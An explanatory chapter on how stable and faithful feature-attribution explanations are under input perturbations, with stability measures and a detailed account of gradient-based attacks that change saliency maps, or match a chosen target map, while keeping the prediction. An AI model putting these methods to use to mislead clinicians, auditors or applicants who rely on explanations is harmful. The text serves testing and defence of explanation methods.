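# Keeping feature-attribution explanations stable and comprehensible under input perturbations

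## Feature attributions, concept explanations and what can disturb them

A feature attribution is a vector of numbers that score how much each part of an input contributed to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. In a photograph the parts are usually pixels, in a text they are words, and in a loan application they are the entries on the form. Developers use attributions to find faults in a model, and doctors, lenders and auditors use them to judge whether to accept its predictions. Experiments since 2017 have shown that a change to the input too small for a person to notice can produce very different scores without changing the prediction. Such changes can also disturb concept explanations, which use named properties such as "black wing" for a bird. To produce stable explanations, one therefore needs to know what each kind measures and which kinds of input change it should withstand.

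### From class score to attribution

A classifier that distinguishes 200 bird species computes 200 class scores for each photograph, one per species. The score of class $c$ on the input $x$, the list of all pixel values, is written $S_c(x)$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, but attribution methods usually start from the scores themselves. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score because an optimiser can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others.

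Their saliency map, an attribution for an image drawn as a picture, rests on an analogy with linear models. If $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of the weight $w_i$ shows how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near one particular photograph a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

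One backward pass through the network yields the derivatives of the class score with respect to all the pixel values. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels and plotted it as brightness. A bright pixel is one where a slight change would move the class score a lot. This sensitivity is easy to mistake for the pixel's contribution to the score, which is a different quantity.

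The gradient multiplied by the pixel value, $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$, is closer to a contribution than the gradient alone. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Because the estimate uses the slope at a single point, it fails where the score has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a one-variable example, $S(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The score rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1, entirely because of $x$, yet the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. Both the gradient and gradient times input therefore make the feature look nearly irrelevant.

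Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, repairs this by collecting slopes along a whole path. One picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal, often a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. One then averages the gradient over that line and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

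$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example above, with 0 as the baseline, the result is 0.993, which is the whole rise. In general, the attributions add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

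A drawback of integrated gradients is that the attribution depends on the baseline. For $S = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), the method assigns one half to each feature if the baseline is (0, 0), but everything to $x_2$ if the baseline is (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid, since each compares the point with a different baseline. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a purely black wing in a photograph of a crow receives no score, however heavily the classifier relies on it.

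LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and Singh, 2016), samples altered copies of the input, records the model's predictions on them and fits a sparse linear model whose coefficients serve as the scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that this sampling adds uncertainty, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a feature's effect on the output over every order in which the features can be added. Calculating it exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, so software often approximates it by sampling. Grad-CAM, explained step by step in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), works on a late layer of an image network. It weights each channel by its average gradient, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part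 as a coarse heatmap. Attention maps show the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different words or image patches. Quite different weights can produce nearly the same prediction, so attention maps are doubtful evidence of what the prediction depends on.

### Explanations made of concepts

A saliency map shows which part of an image mattered, but not what about that part mattered. Bright pixels on a bird's wing may reflect its colour, its shape or the pattern of its feathers. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revisits an older design that names these properties. A function $g$ turns the photograph $x$ into scores for a fixed list of human-readable concepts, and a function $f$ predicts the species from those scores alone, so the whole model is $f(g(x))$. For one photograph, $g$ might give high scores to "black wing" and "hooked beak" and a low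 score to "red breast", and this scored list is both the input to $f$ and the explanation of its prediction.

Their bird dataset, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and they used 112 concepts. The best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. But a person can correct the bottleneck model's predictions by changing its concept values. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur in a knee x-ray is an artefact can overwrite that value, and the model recomputes the severity of the arthritis.

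Concept explanations usually report each concept as either present or absent. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks*, count a concept as present when its score exceeds 0.5. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore removes the concept from the explanation, while a change of that size in a saliency map would barely be visible.

### Perturbations and their budgets

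A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ added to the input, so the model receives $x + \delta$ instead of $x$. The budget $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation's maximum size, measured by a chosen norm. Under the L-infinity norm, no single value may change by more than the budget, $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$. Under the L2 norm, the limit applies to the vector's overall length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, chose L-infinity because it tightly controls how much each feature can change.

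Many of their examples use $\varepsilon = 8$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each red, green or blue value may rise or fall by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A value of 120, for example, stays between 112 and 128. On a scale from 0 to 1 the same budget is 0.031, so a budget has to be stated with its scale. The norm matters as much. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if every one of them moves by 8, the change has an L2 length of about 3,104. An L2 budget of that size would also allow 148 values to switch from 0 to 255 while the rest stay the same. This would leave a few glaring specks, which the L-infinity budget of 8 rules out.

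A prediction-preserving perturbation has to meet two conditions, the budget and an unchanged class:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max_c S_c(x + \delta) = \arg\max_c S_c(x)$$

The perturbation has to preserve only the predicted class, so the class's score and the model's confidence may change. In a concept model, such a perturbation can remove a relevant concept from the explanation, add an irrelevant one, or do both.

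Perturbations can be accidental or deliberate. Sensor noise changes each pixel independently, and Ghorbani and colleagues imitate it by adding or subtracting $\varepsilon$ at random. Someone who perturbs an image deliberately chooses the direction of change at every pixel so that the small effects add up. Measurement bias, such as a shift in a scanner's calibration, is accidental but pushes many pixels in a consistent direction, and may do more harm than noise of the same size. It also matters to a defender whether the model's training covered that kind of perturbation (a known perturbation) or not (an unknown one).

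Because people act on explanations, an attacker can do harm by altering an explanation without changing the prediction. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a scan as malignant, and a clinician uses the saliency map to decide where to take the biopsy. If a second scan looks the same to the eye and gets the same label, but its map is brightest over a different region, the clinician would take tissue from the wrong place. Ghorbani and colleagues raise this danger for medical images and note that such attacks may be especially hard to detect because the label has not changed.

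Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe the attacker's aim as deceiving the recipient of the explanation. They say this would matter in audits and in systems that help judges with bail decisions, among other settings. A lender might accept a model's refusal of a loan but want the explanation to cite the applicant's income instead of their postcode.

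That lender, however, probably owns the model and would find it easier to alter the model than the applications. LIME and SHAP query a model on artificial inputs that often look unlike any real case. As Sarpong and Commey recount, a model can give biased outputs for real applicants and harmless ones for the artificial inputs, so that neither method's explanations reveal the bias. Baniecki and Biecek distinguish input attacks, which replace $x$ with $x'$ and leave the model $f$ unchanged, from model manipulation, which replaces $f$ with $f'$ and leaves the data unchanged. Attackers can also poison the training data or plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger pattern. Work on stability under input perturbations holds the model fixed, so an explanation method that passes every such stability test may still mislead about a model that its owner has rigged.

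### Stable, faithful and comprehensible

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes little and the predicted class stays the same. It is faithful if it reports what the model's prediction depends on. It is comprehensible if it agrees with what people know about the domain, which is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning. For Li and colleagues, comprehensibility depends on consistency with human insight and real-world logic. In their example of a failure, a model predicts "Dog" and explains it with "Wings" and "Plume", which are easy words to understand but don't describe a dog. Li and colleagues measure comprehensibility as agreement with written rules that link concepts to one another and to classes.

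Each of these properties can occur without the other two. For example, a method could return the same uniform grey map for every image. Sarpong and Commey list a formal stability condition under which the distance between two attributions may be at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. The grey map satisfies it with $L = 0$, the lowest possible value. But the map is the same for a crow and a dog, and for a trained network and one with random weights, so it carries no information about the image or the network. A stability score alone will always favour methods whose output is closer to this map.

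An explanation can be comprehensible without being stable or faithful. For example, a program could print two true facts about crows, drawn at random from a field guide, whenever the classifier outputs "crow". An ornithologist would find no errors in these facts, but they would change from one run to the next and have no connection with how the classifier reached its answer.

Real concept models can come close to this. Koh and colleagues cleaned up their noisy bird labels by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wing", including a crow whose wings are out of view. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these labels match the annotations of the individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model can therefore predict every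 concept label correctly by recognising the species and looking up its concepts. When they restricted a model to small image patches, so that each concept score could be traced to its source, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts relied on the bird's head. In concept embedding models, a popular variant of the bottleneck design, the scores barely changed when the researchers covered the part of the bird that the concept describes. The resulting explanations describe the species correctly but are a poor account of the evidence in the photograph.

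A small calculation shows that an attribution can be faithful without being stable or comprehensible. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the brightness of two patches of sky behind a bird, and suppose that a badly trained model's score for "crow" is the larger of the two. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), which puts all the importance on $x_1$. At (0.99, 1.00) the gradient is (0, 1), which puts it all on $x_2$. The score is 1.00 both times. Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gives the same two attributions. Each is faithful to the model at its own input, but a small change in the input moves all the importance from one patch to the other, and a birdwatcher would not accept either patch of sky as evidence of a crow. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that their own results are similar, in that the saliency map correctly captures the network's sensitivity before and after the perturbation,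 and the network itself is fragile. A method that holds the map still while the network's sensitivity changes therefore makes the map more stable but less faithful.

A faithful explanation that clashes with domain knowledge can be the most useful kind. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christian" and "Atheism" with 92.4% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the collection that would not help it classify documents from elsewhere. The explanation described the model correctly, even though it made no sense as an account of religious writing. Replacing the offending words in the explanation with sensible theological ones would have made it more comprehensible without fixing the model.

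## Measuring how far an explanation has moved

Stability is the easiest of these properties to measure, because it doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. The tester computes the attribution $\phi$ for the original input and $\phi'$ for the perturbed input, then compares the two vectors. Different measures of similarity can give opposite results for the same pair, so the tester should choose one before testing, based on how the recipient will use the explanation. A loan applicant who is given the two main reasons for a refusal needs those two reasons to stay the same. A radiologist reading a heatmap needs the same region to stay bright, but would not notice if the brightest spots shifted by one pixel.

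### Comparing two attributions

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that are still among the top $k$ after the perturbation. If $T_k$ and $T'_k$ are the sets before and after, it equals $|T_k \cap T'_k|/k$. It does not depend on how features are ranked within each set or outside it.

Rank correlations use the order of all $d$ features. Spearman's coefficient compares each feature's rank before and after, $R_i$ and $R'_i$:

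$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - R'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Kendall's coefficient $\tau$ is the number of feature pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Like Spearman's coefficient, it runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Kendall for single explanations, because it is more sensitive to local swaps, and Spearman for overall trends. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's measure as the share of pairs in the same order, so 0.5 rather than 0 means no relation on that scale.

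Cosine similarity works with the scores themselves. It is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, $\phi \cdot \phi' / (\|\phi\| \|\phi'\|)$, so doubling every score in one map does not affect it. Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from image processing and compares the two maps window by window, using their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{\phi\phi'}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{\phi\phi'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)}$$

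The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1, and the score can fall below 0 where one map is bright and the other is dark.

Centre-of-mass shift is the distance that an explanation's centre of mass moves when the input is perturbed. For a row of pixels, the centre of mass is the average position weighted by absolute importance, $\sum_i i\,|\phi_i| / \sum_i |\phi_i|$. The shift can be zero even after a large change, for example when importance spreads evenly from the middle to both edges.

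A row of eight pixels is enough to make these measures disagree. Let the original scores be

$$\phi = (4, 10, 5, 9, 3, 2, 1, 0)$$

One perturbation moves the two peaks one pixel to the right, giving $(4, 5, 10, 3, 9, 2, 1, 0)$. Another moves them to the right end, giving $(4, 1, 5, 0, 3, 2, 10, 9)$.

| Measure | Slide by one pixel | Jump to the far end |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Spearman | 0.69 | −0.71 |
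| Kendall | 0.57 | −0.43 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| SSIM, one window, scores scaled to 0–1 | 0.34 | −0.76 |
| Shift of the centre of mass | 0.32 pixels | 2.38 pixels |

Top-2 overlap is zero for both the slide and the jump, although on a photograph a viewer would hardly notice the slide and would easily notice the jump. Spearman correlation is fairly high for the slide, partly because the three least important pixels kept their ranks and count as much as the peaks. In a large image, most scores are near zero, so the order of unimportant pixels can dominate a rank correlation.

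The slide is harmless only because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing. If the eight numbers came from a loan application, with income second and postcode third, the same slide would change the main reason given for the refusal, and an overlap of 0 would be the correct score.

### The largest change near an input

These measures compare one pair of inputs, whereas stability concerns everything near an input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, look for the largest ratio between the change in the explanation and the change in the input:

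$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2}{\|x' - x\|_2}$$

This is a local Lipschitz estimate. They searched for the maximum with Bayesian optimisation, which picks each trial input based on earlier ones, and allowed 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. Tiny perturbations make little sense for categorical data, so for that data they took the maximum over nearby real test cases. No particular value is ideal, and they used the estimate only to compare methods. In one example, perturbing a photograph of a bull mastiff changed the saliency map drastically, while the class probability only went from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

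Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the denominator. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

The difference between the two measures matters wherever a network has a kink. In the earlier model, whose score for "crow" is the larger of two brightness values, the gradient moves by $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, between (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), while the input moves by 0.014, a ratio of 100. Between (1.000, 0.999) and (0.999, 1.000) the ratio is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the points approach each other, while max-sensitivity stays at 1.41. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, have many such kinks, and Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly for this reason.

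Multiplying a method's scores by ten multiplies both quantities by ten, so *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) first rescales every map to unit length. It then estimates the maximum from 50 random perturbations with $r = 0.1$, the settings of Yeh and colleagues. The largest value from 50 random trials is only a lower bound on the true maximum, and with thousands of pixels, a random perturbation rarely points in the worst direction.

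### Allowing for small shifts

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that the problem in the eight-pixel row has made attributions look more fragile than they are. They widen the set of top pixels to $N_w(T_k)$, which contains every pixel at most $w$ rows and $w$ columns away from a top-k pixel. Their overlap measure, LENS (for "locality-sensitive"), is the share of the new top pixels that lie in the widened old set, $|N_w(T_k) \cap T'_k|/k$, or the share of the old top pixels that lie in the widened new set. With $w = 1$, the slide in the example scores 1 in both directions and the jump scores 0.

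Before computing rank correlations, they average each score with its neighbours. They prove that this never increases the L2 distance between two maps. For the slide in the eight-pixel row, averaging reduces the distance from 11.0 to 3.7 and raises the cosine similarity from 0.74 to 0.96. The cosine similarity for the jump reaches only 0.54.

Allowing a small tolerance in pixel position greatly increases the measured overlap between explanations. After an attack on one photograph of a flower, only 14% of the top 1,000 pixels in the integrated-gradients map were still in the top 1,000. With a tolerance of two pixels, the overlap was 62% when matching one map to the other and 40% in the reverse direction. On two sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, the average overlap after the attack was near 40%, and a one-pixel tolerance raised it above 90%.

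Random noise, which Ghorbani and colleagues used as a baseline for their attacks, also appears to change explanations a lot under the strict measure. For a standard ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photographs, randomly adding or subtracting a fixed amount left a top-k overlap of 0.26 for integrated gradients and 0.38 for the plain gradient. Allowing a tolerance of three pixels raised these to 0.71 and 0.79.

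But any tolerance raises the score, even for unrelated maps. In the eight-pixel row, the widened set covers five of the eight pixels, so two peaks placed at random would score 0.63 on average. Kamath and colleagues also propose choosing top pixels that are spread apart. With this change and a two-pixel tolerance, the flower's overlap rises from 0.14 to 0.95. However, the windows around 1,000 pixels could cover up to 25,000 pixels, and the flower images have only 16,384. Two unrelated maps might score nearly as high, so any report of a tolerant score should also include the score for unrelated maps.

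The survey of human viewers gives the tolerant measure limited support. About 70% of the answers were counted as agreeing with it and 30% as agreeing with top-k overlap, but the 70% included answers from people who found the two maps dissimilar and thought both seemed to fit the image.

Measures can rank methods differently on real heatmaps too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) compared maps by L2 distance, SSIM and an agreement score that averages over neighbouring pixels before comparing. On JPEG-compressed skin-lesion images, with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM) scored higher than SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, on both agreement (0.83 against 0.77) and SSIM (0.78 against 0.61). SmoothGrad did clearly better on L2 distance, where lower is better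 (9.6 against 25.9). That result may reflect the scale of the maps more than their stability, since a broad, bright heatmap has more total brightness to shift than a sparse one. Repetto and colleagues recommend a spatial measure where position matters, and note that the field has no established standard.

### Counting only unchanged predictions

Repetto and colleagues applied the compression to every test image, and the network's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.77, so some of the maps they compared must explain different predictions. If a perturbation changes the prediction from "crow" to "raven", the explanation should change too, and a low similarity isn't evidence against the attribution method.

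Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, discarded every such pair and reported the share that remained. They used five perturbations, each at one strength: rotation by 15 degrees, a horizontal shift of 20 pixels, brightness times 1.5, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on a 0–1 scale, and JPEG compression at quality 40. The benchmark covers four networks, three datasets and about 70,000 images. For each remaining pair, they averaged SSIM, Spearman's coefficient and the Jaccard overlap of the top 100 values (the number of values in both sets divided by the number in either). The results on ImageNet were as follows.

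| Method | SSIM | Spearman, rescaled | Jaccard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from sampled gradients. The four methods came in the same order on all three datasets.

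The averages work out only if the Spearman column lists $(\rho + 1)/2$, a scale on which 0.5 means no correlation. Integrated gradients' 0.603 then corresponds to a correlation of only 0.21, and LIME's 0.582 to 0.16, so the order of importance was barely preserved for either method. A Jaccard value of 0.06 means that about 11 of 100 values are shared. Because those 100 are drawn from 150,528 values, a shift of one pixel could cause much of the lost overlap.

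Grad-CAM's lead comes at least partly from its coarseness. It computes a 7 by 7 grid and enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the coarse grid absorbs local changes. LIME's random sampling puts it at a disadvantage.

The filter removed most pairs. On average, 34.5% kept their class under noise and 30.9% under rotation, but only 1.0% did under compression, 0.8% under the brightness change and 0.1% under the shift. These rates are hard to reconcile with the 63.3% that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar give for ImageNet across all perturbations, because even if every perturbation had reached its highest listed rate, the average would be 41%. The set-up also lowered the rates on the other two datasets. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they gave each network a new output layer without fine-tuning it, and for CIFAR-10 they enlarged images of 32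 by 32 pixels sevenfold. The ImageNet scores therefore deserve the most weight.

Rotation and shift produced a lower average score (0.497) than brightness and noise (0.557) or compression (0.576). But the formulas compare the saliency maps pixel by pixel without realigning them, so when a bird tilts by 15 degrees and its map tilts with it, the score falls even though the explanation is the same. A fairer test would undo the rotation before comparing the maps.

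### Separating the method from the network

Even with the class held fixed, the result still depends partly on the network's own sensitivity. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that existing measures therefore count the network's weaknesses as faults of the attribution method. Images that look alike to a person may be quite different to the network. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when uniform noise of up to 0.05 was added, and 85% when the noise was up to 0.06.

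They count two inputs as similar only if the network's score for the predicted class is similar as well:

$$|S_c(x) - S_c(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|x - x'\|_2 \le \rho$$

Here $\rho$ is a distance limit, not Spearman's coefficient. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average L2 distance between the attributions of $x$ and those of such inputs, so lower is better. They produce the inputs with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They train a separate generator for each original image, using about 1,500 copies of that image.

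The test used two networks for each of three datasets, one trained fully and one trained for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. A measure that captures only the attribution method should rank the methods in the same order on both networks. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last on the fully trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the briefly trained one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks for every dataset.

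However, a constant order is weak evidence, because an alphabetical order would be just as constant. OSR also uses raw distances, so a method with small scores will tend to do well on any network, and this alone could keep the order constant.

More fundamentally, equal scores do not guarantee equal gradients. The points (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) in the brightness example meet OSR's condition on the score perfectly, and OSR would still charge the method with a change that comes from the network. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows how closely the two are tied. For SmoothGrad and for a version of LIME, it proves that the explanation changes at most $L$ times as much as the input, with

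$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

The numerator is the network's largest gradient, and $\sigma$ is the width of the method's noise. Doubling the largest gradient doubles the bound for both methods.

Kiourti and colleagues are right that a stability figure from one network does not carry over to another. But separating the network's effect from the explanation method's may not help someone who has to deliver explanations, since the recipient gets the combined output. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) propose evaluating the two jointly in such cases. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer debugging a model wants to see its erratic dependence on background noise, while someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data may need explanations that are steadier than the model. To choose between methods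 for a given network, one can run them all on that network, with their maps scaled alike.

### What a stability report must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, on the grounds that an attribution means little without its assumptions. The same is true of a stability score, so a report has to give the norm, the budget and the scale of the input. It also has to say whether the prediction stayed the same and what share of the pairs passed that filter. It should give $k$, any tolerance or rescaling, and how the measure treats negative scores. *Uncertainty Gating* ranks features by absolute size, whereas Repetto and colleagues keep only positive scores, so a strongly negative feature can rank first under one convention and be dropped under the other.

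The report also needs both the average over random perturbations, which shows the effect of sensor noise, and the worst case, which shows what an attacker could do. Averaging over images can also hide failures: the mean overlap can be 0.9 even if one image in ten loses all its top features. With invented figures, an entry might read: "L-infinity budget of 8 on a 0–255 scale; 470 of 500 images kept their class; top-1,000 overlap with two-pixel tolerance, mean 0.81, lowest found 0.22; unrelated maps 0.15." The worst case is labelled "lowest found" because a more thorough search might find a lower value.

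## Searching for a perturbation that changes the explanation and keeps the prediction

How low the "lowest found" similarity turns out to be depends on how well the tester searched. Instead of perturbing at random, an attacker, or a tester playing that part, calculates which way to move each input value. This is a constrained optimisation problem. The aim is to find the change $\delta$ that moves the attribution furthest without exceeding the budget or changing the predicted class:

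$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\phi(x), \phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \;\; \arg\max_c S_c(x+\delta) = \arg\max_c S_c(x)$$

$D$ can be any measure of the distance between two attributions. For an image, the perturbed pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255.

### Stepping towards a different map

Ghorbani and colleagues search for the perturbation in many small steps. They first divide the absolute value of each score by the total of the absolute values, so that each map adds up to one. Otherwise the search could lower the top scores by shrinking the whole map, without changing the order of importance.

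They offer three goals, each with its own $D$. In the top-k attack, $D$ is minus the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map, so raising $D$ drains importance from those pixels. In the mass-centre attack, $D$ is the distance between the old and new centres of mass. In the targeted attack, it is the total score inside a region that the attacker picks, such as a patch of sky. Whatever the goal, each step has the same form:

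$$x^{(p)} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(p-1)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D\big)\Big)$$

Each step raises or lowers every pixel value by $\alpha$, whichever increases $D$, then clips the values to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 steps with $\alpha = 0.5$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a pixel can reach the edge of its allowed range in 16 steps, and the remaining steps allow it to change direction. The algorithm returns the image with the largest $D$ among those that the network still assigns to the original class.

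This rule enforces the class condition only by discarding images. If the path crosses into another class early and stays there, most of the steps are wasted. Repetto and colleagues therefore add the cross-entropy loss for the original class to the objective, as a penalty that grows as that class loses probability. The penalty makes a change of class less likely but cannot rule it out, so they also check the class at every step.

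### A smooth stand-in for ReLU

The step formula uses the gradient of $D$. When the attribution is itself a gradient, computing this requires differentiating the network twice. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero on each piece and the formula gives no direction.

The two patches of sky with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ show the difficulty. The score for "crow" was the larger of the two, which equals $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At (1.00, 0.99) all the importance lies on $x_1$, and making $x_1$ slightly darker leaves its importance at exactly 1 until the two values cross. The search gets no hint that a crossing is near. Ghorbani and colleagues solve this by replacing ReLU, during the search only, with a smooth curve called softplus:

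$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

With $\beta = 100$, the importance of $x_1$ at the same point is 0.73, and it falls by about 20 per unit as $x_1$ darkens. The search now has a direction to follow, which is to darken $x_1$ and brighten $x_2$. One step of 0.01 leads to (0.99, 1.00), where the original ReLU network puts all the importance on $x_2$.

A large $\beta$ follows ReLU closely but brings back the first problem, since with $\beta = 10{,}000$ the rate in this example is around $10^{-40}$, effectively zero. A small $\beta$ gives a strong signal, but about a network that differs more from the real one. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, got slightly better results by raising $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search. Both groups tested the finished images on the original ReLU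 network.

### Moving the map away, or towards a chosen picture

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores features by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image. Even random noise, which added or subtracted 8 from each pixel value, left on average less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in common with the original explanation for all three methods. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced both the overlap and the rank correlation much further.

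The random noise hardly altered the overall shape of the maps, however, and this was where the attacks differed from it most. The mass-centre attack produced the most visible changes. The attacks worked on all three explanation methods, though the integrated gradients maps were the hardest to change. In one targeted attack, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the brightest part of each map moved to a cloud above the truck. There is no average for the targeted attack because someone has to pick a sensible region for each photograph.

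They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by scoring the training examples that contributed to it. For a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after one step with a budget of 8.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. Instead of maximising a distance, they minimise the distance to a target map $\phi^t$:

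$$\mathcal{L} = \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi^t\|^2 + \gamma \, \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|^2$$

Here $g$ is the network's whole output vector, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight is given to preserving it. The perturbation should keep the scores of all classes the same, not just the predicted class, so someone monitoring the model's confidence would see nothing unusual.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested six attribution methods. For each, they took 100 random ImageNet images and used the map of a second random image as the target. The methods were the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and three that modify the backward pass through the network, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The search took 500 to 1,500 steps on VGG-16, a large convolutional network. The predicted class stayed the same for every image, the median change in the output vector was about 0.001,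 and the new maps closely resembled their targets. In one example, the map of a dog photograph became that of a cat, and in another, the map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated". Results on three other networks were comparable.

They set no fixed perturbation budget. They started the search from the original image and measured afterwards how similar the two images were. Their results therefore show that a barely visible change can produce almost any map, but not how much of this an attacker could achieve with a budget of 8 or 4. They trace the success to how sharply the network's gradient changes direction between nearby inputs.

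### The same attack on sound and on image–text models

Both methods need the model's weights because they differentiate the model. This is a serious obstacle for outsiders unless the weights are public, but not for a tester who owns the model. Recent work that also uses the weights has extended the attack to other kinds of data, where the main difficulty is defining a change that people won't notice.

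In sound, equal changes in amplitude are not equally audible, because a loud sound masks quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, compute a masking threshold $T(x)$ for each recording and penalise only the part of the perturbation's spectrum that rises above it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{audibility}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 20\log_{10}|\mathcal{F}(\delta)| - T(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

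$\mathcal{F}(\delta)$ is the perturbation split into frequencies. One further term lowers the cosine similarity between the old and new maps, and another penalises a changed prediction. Amplitude also has a hard limit, but the paper gives no value for it.

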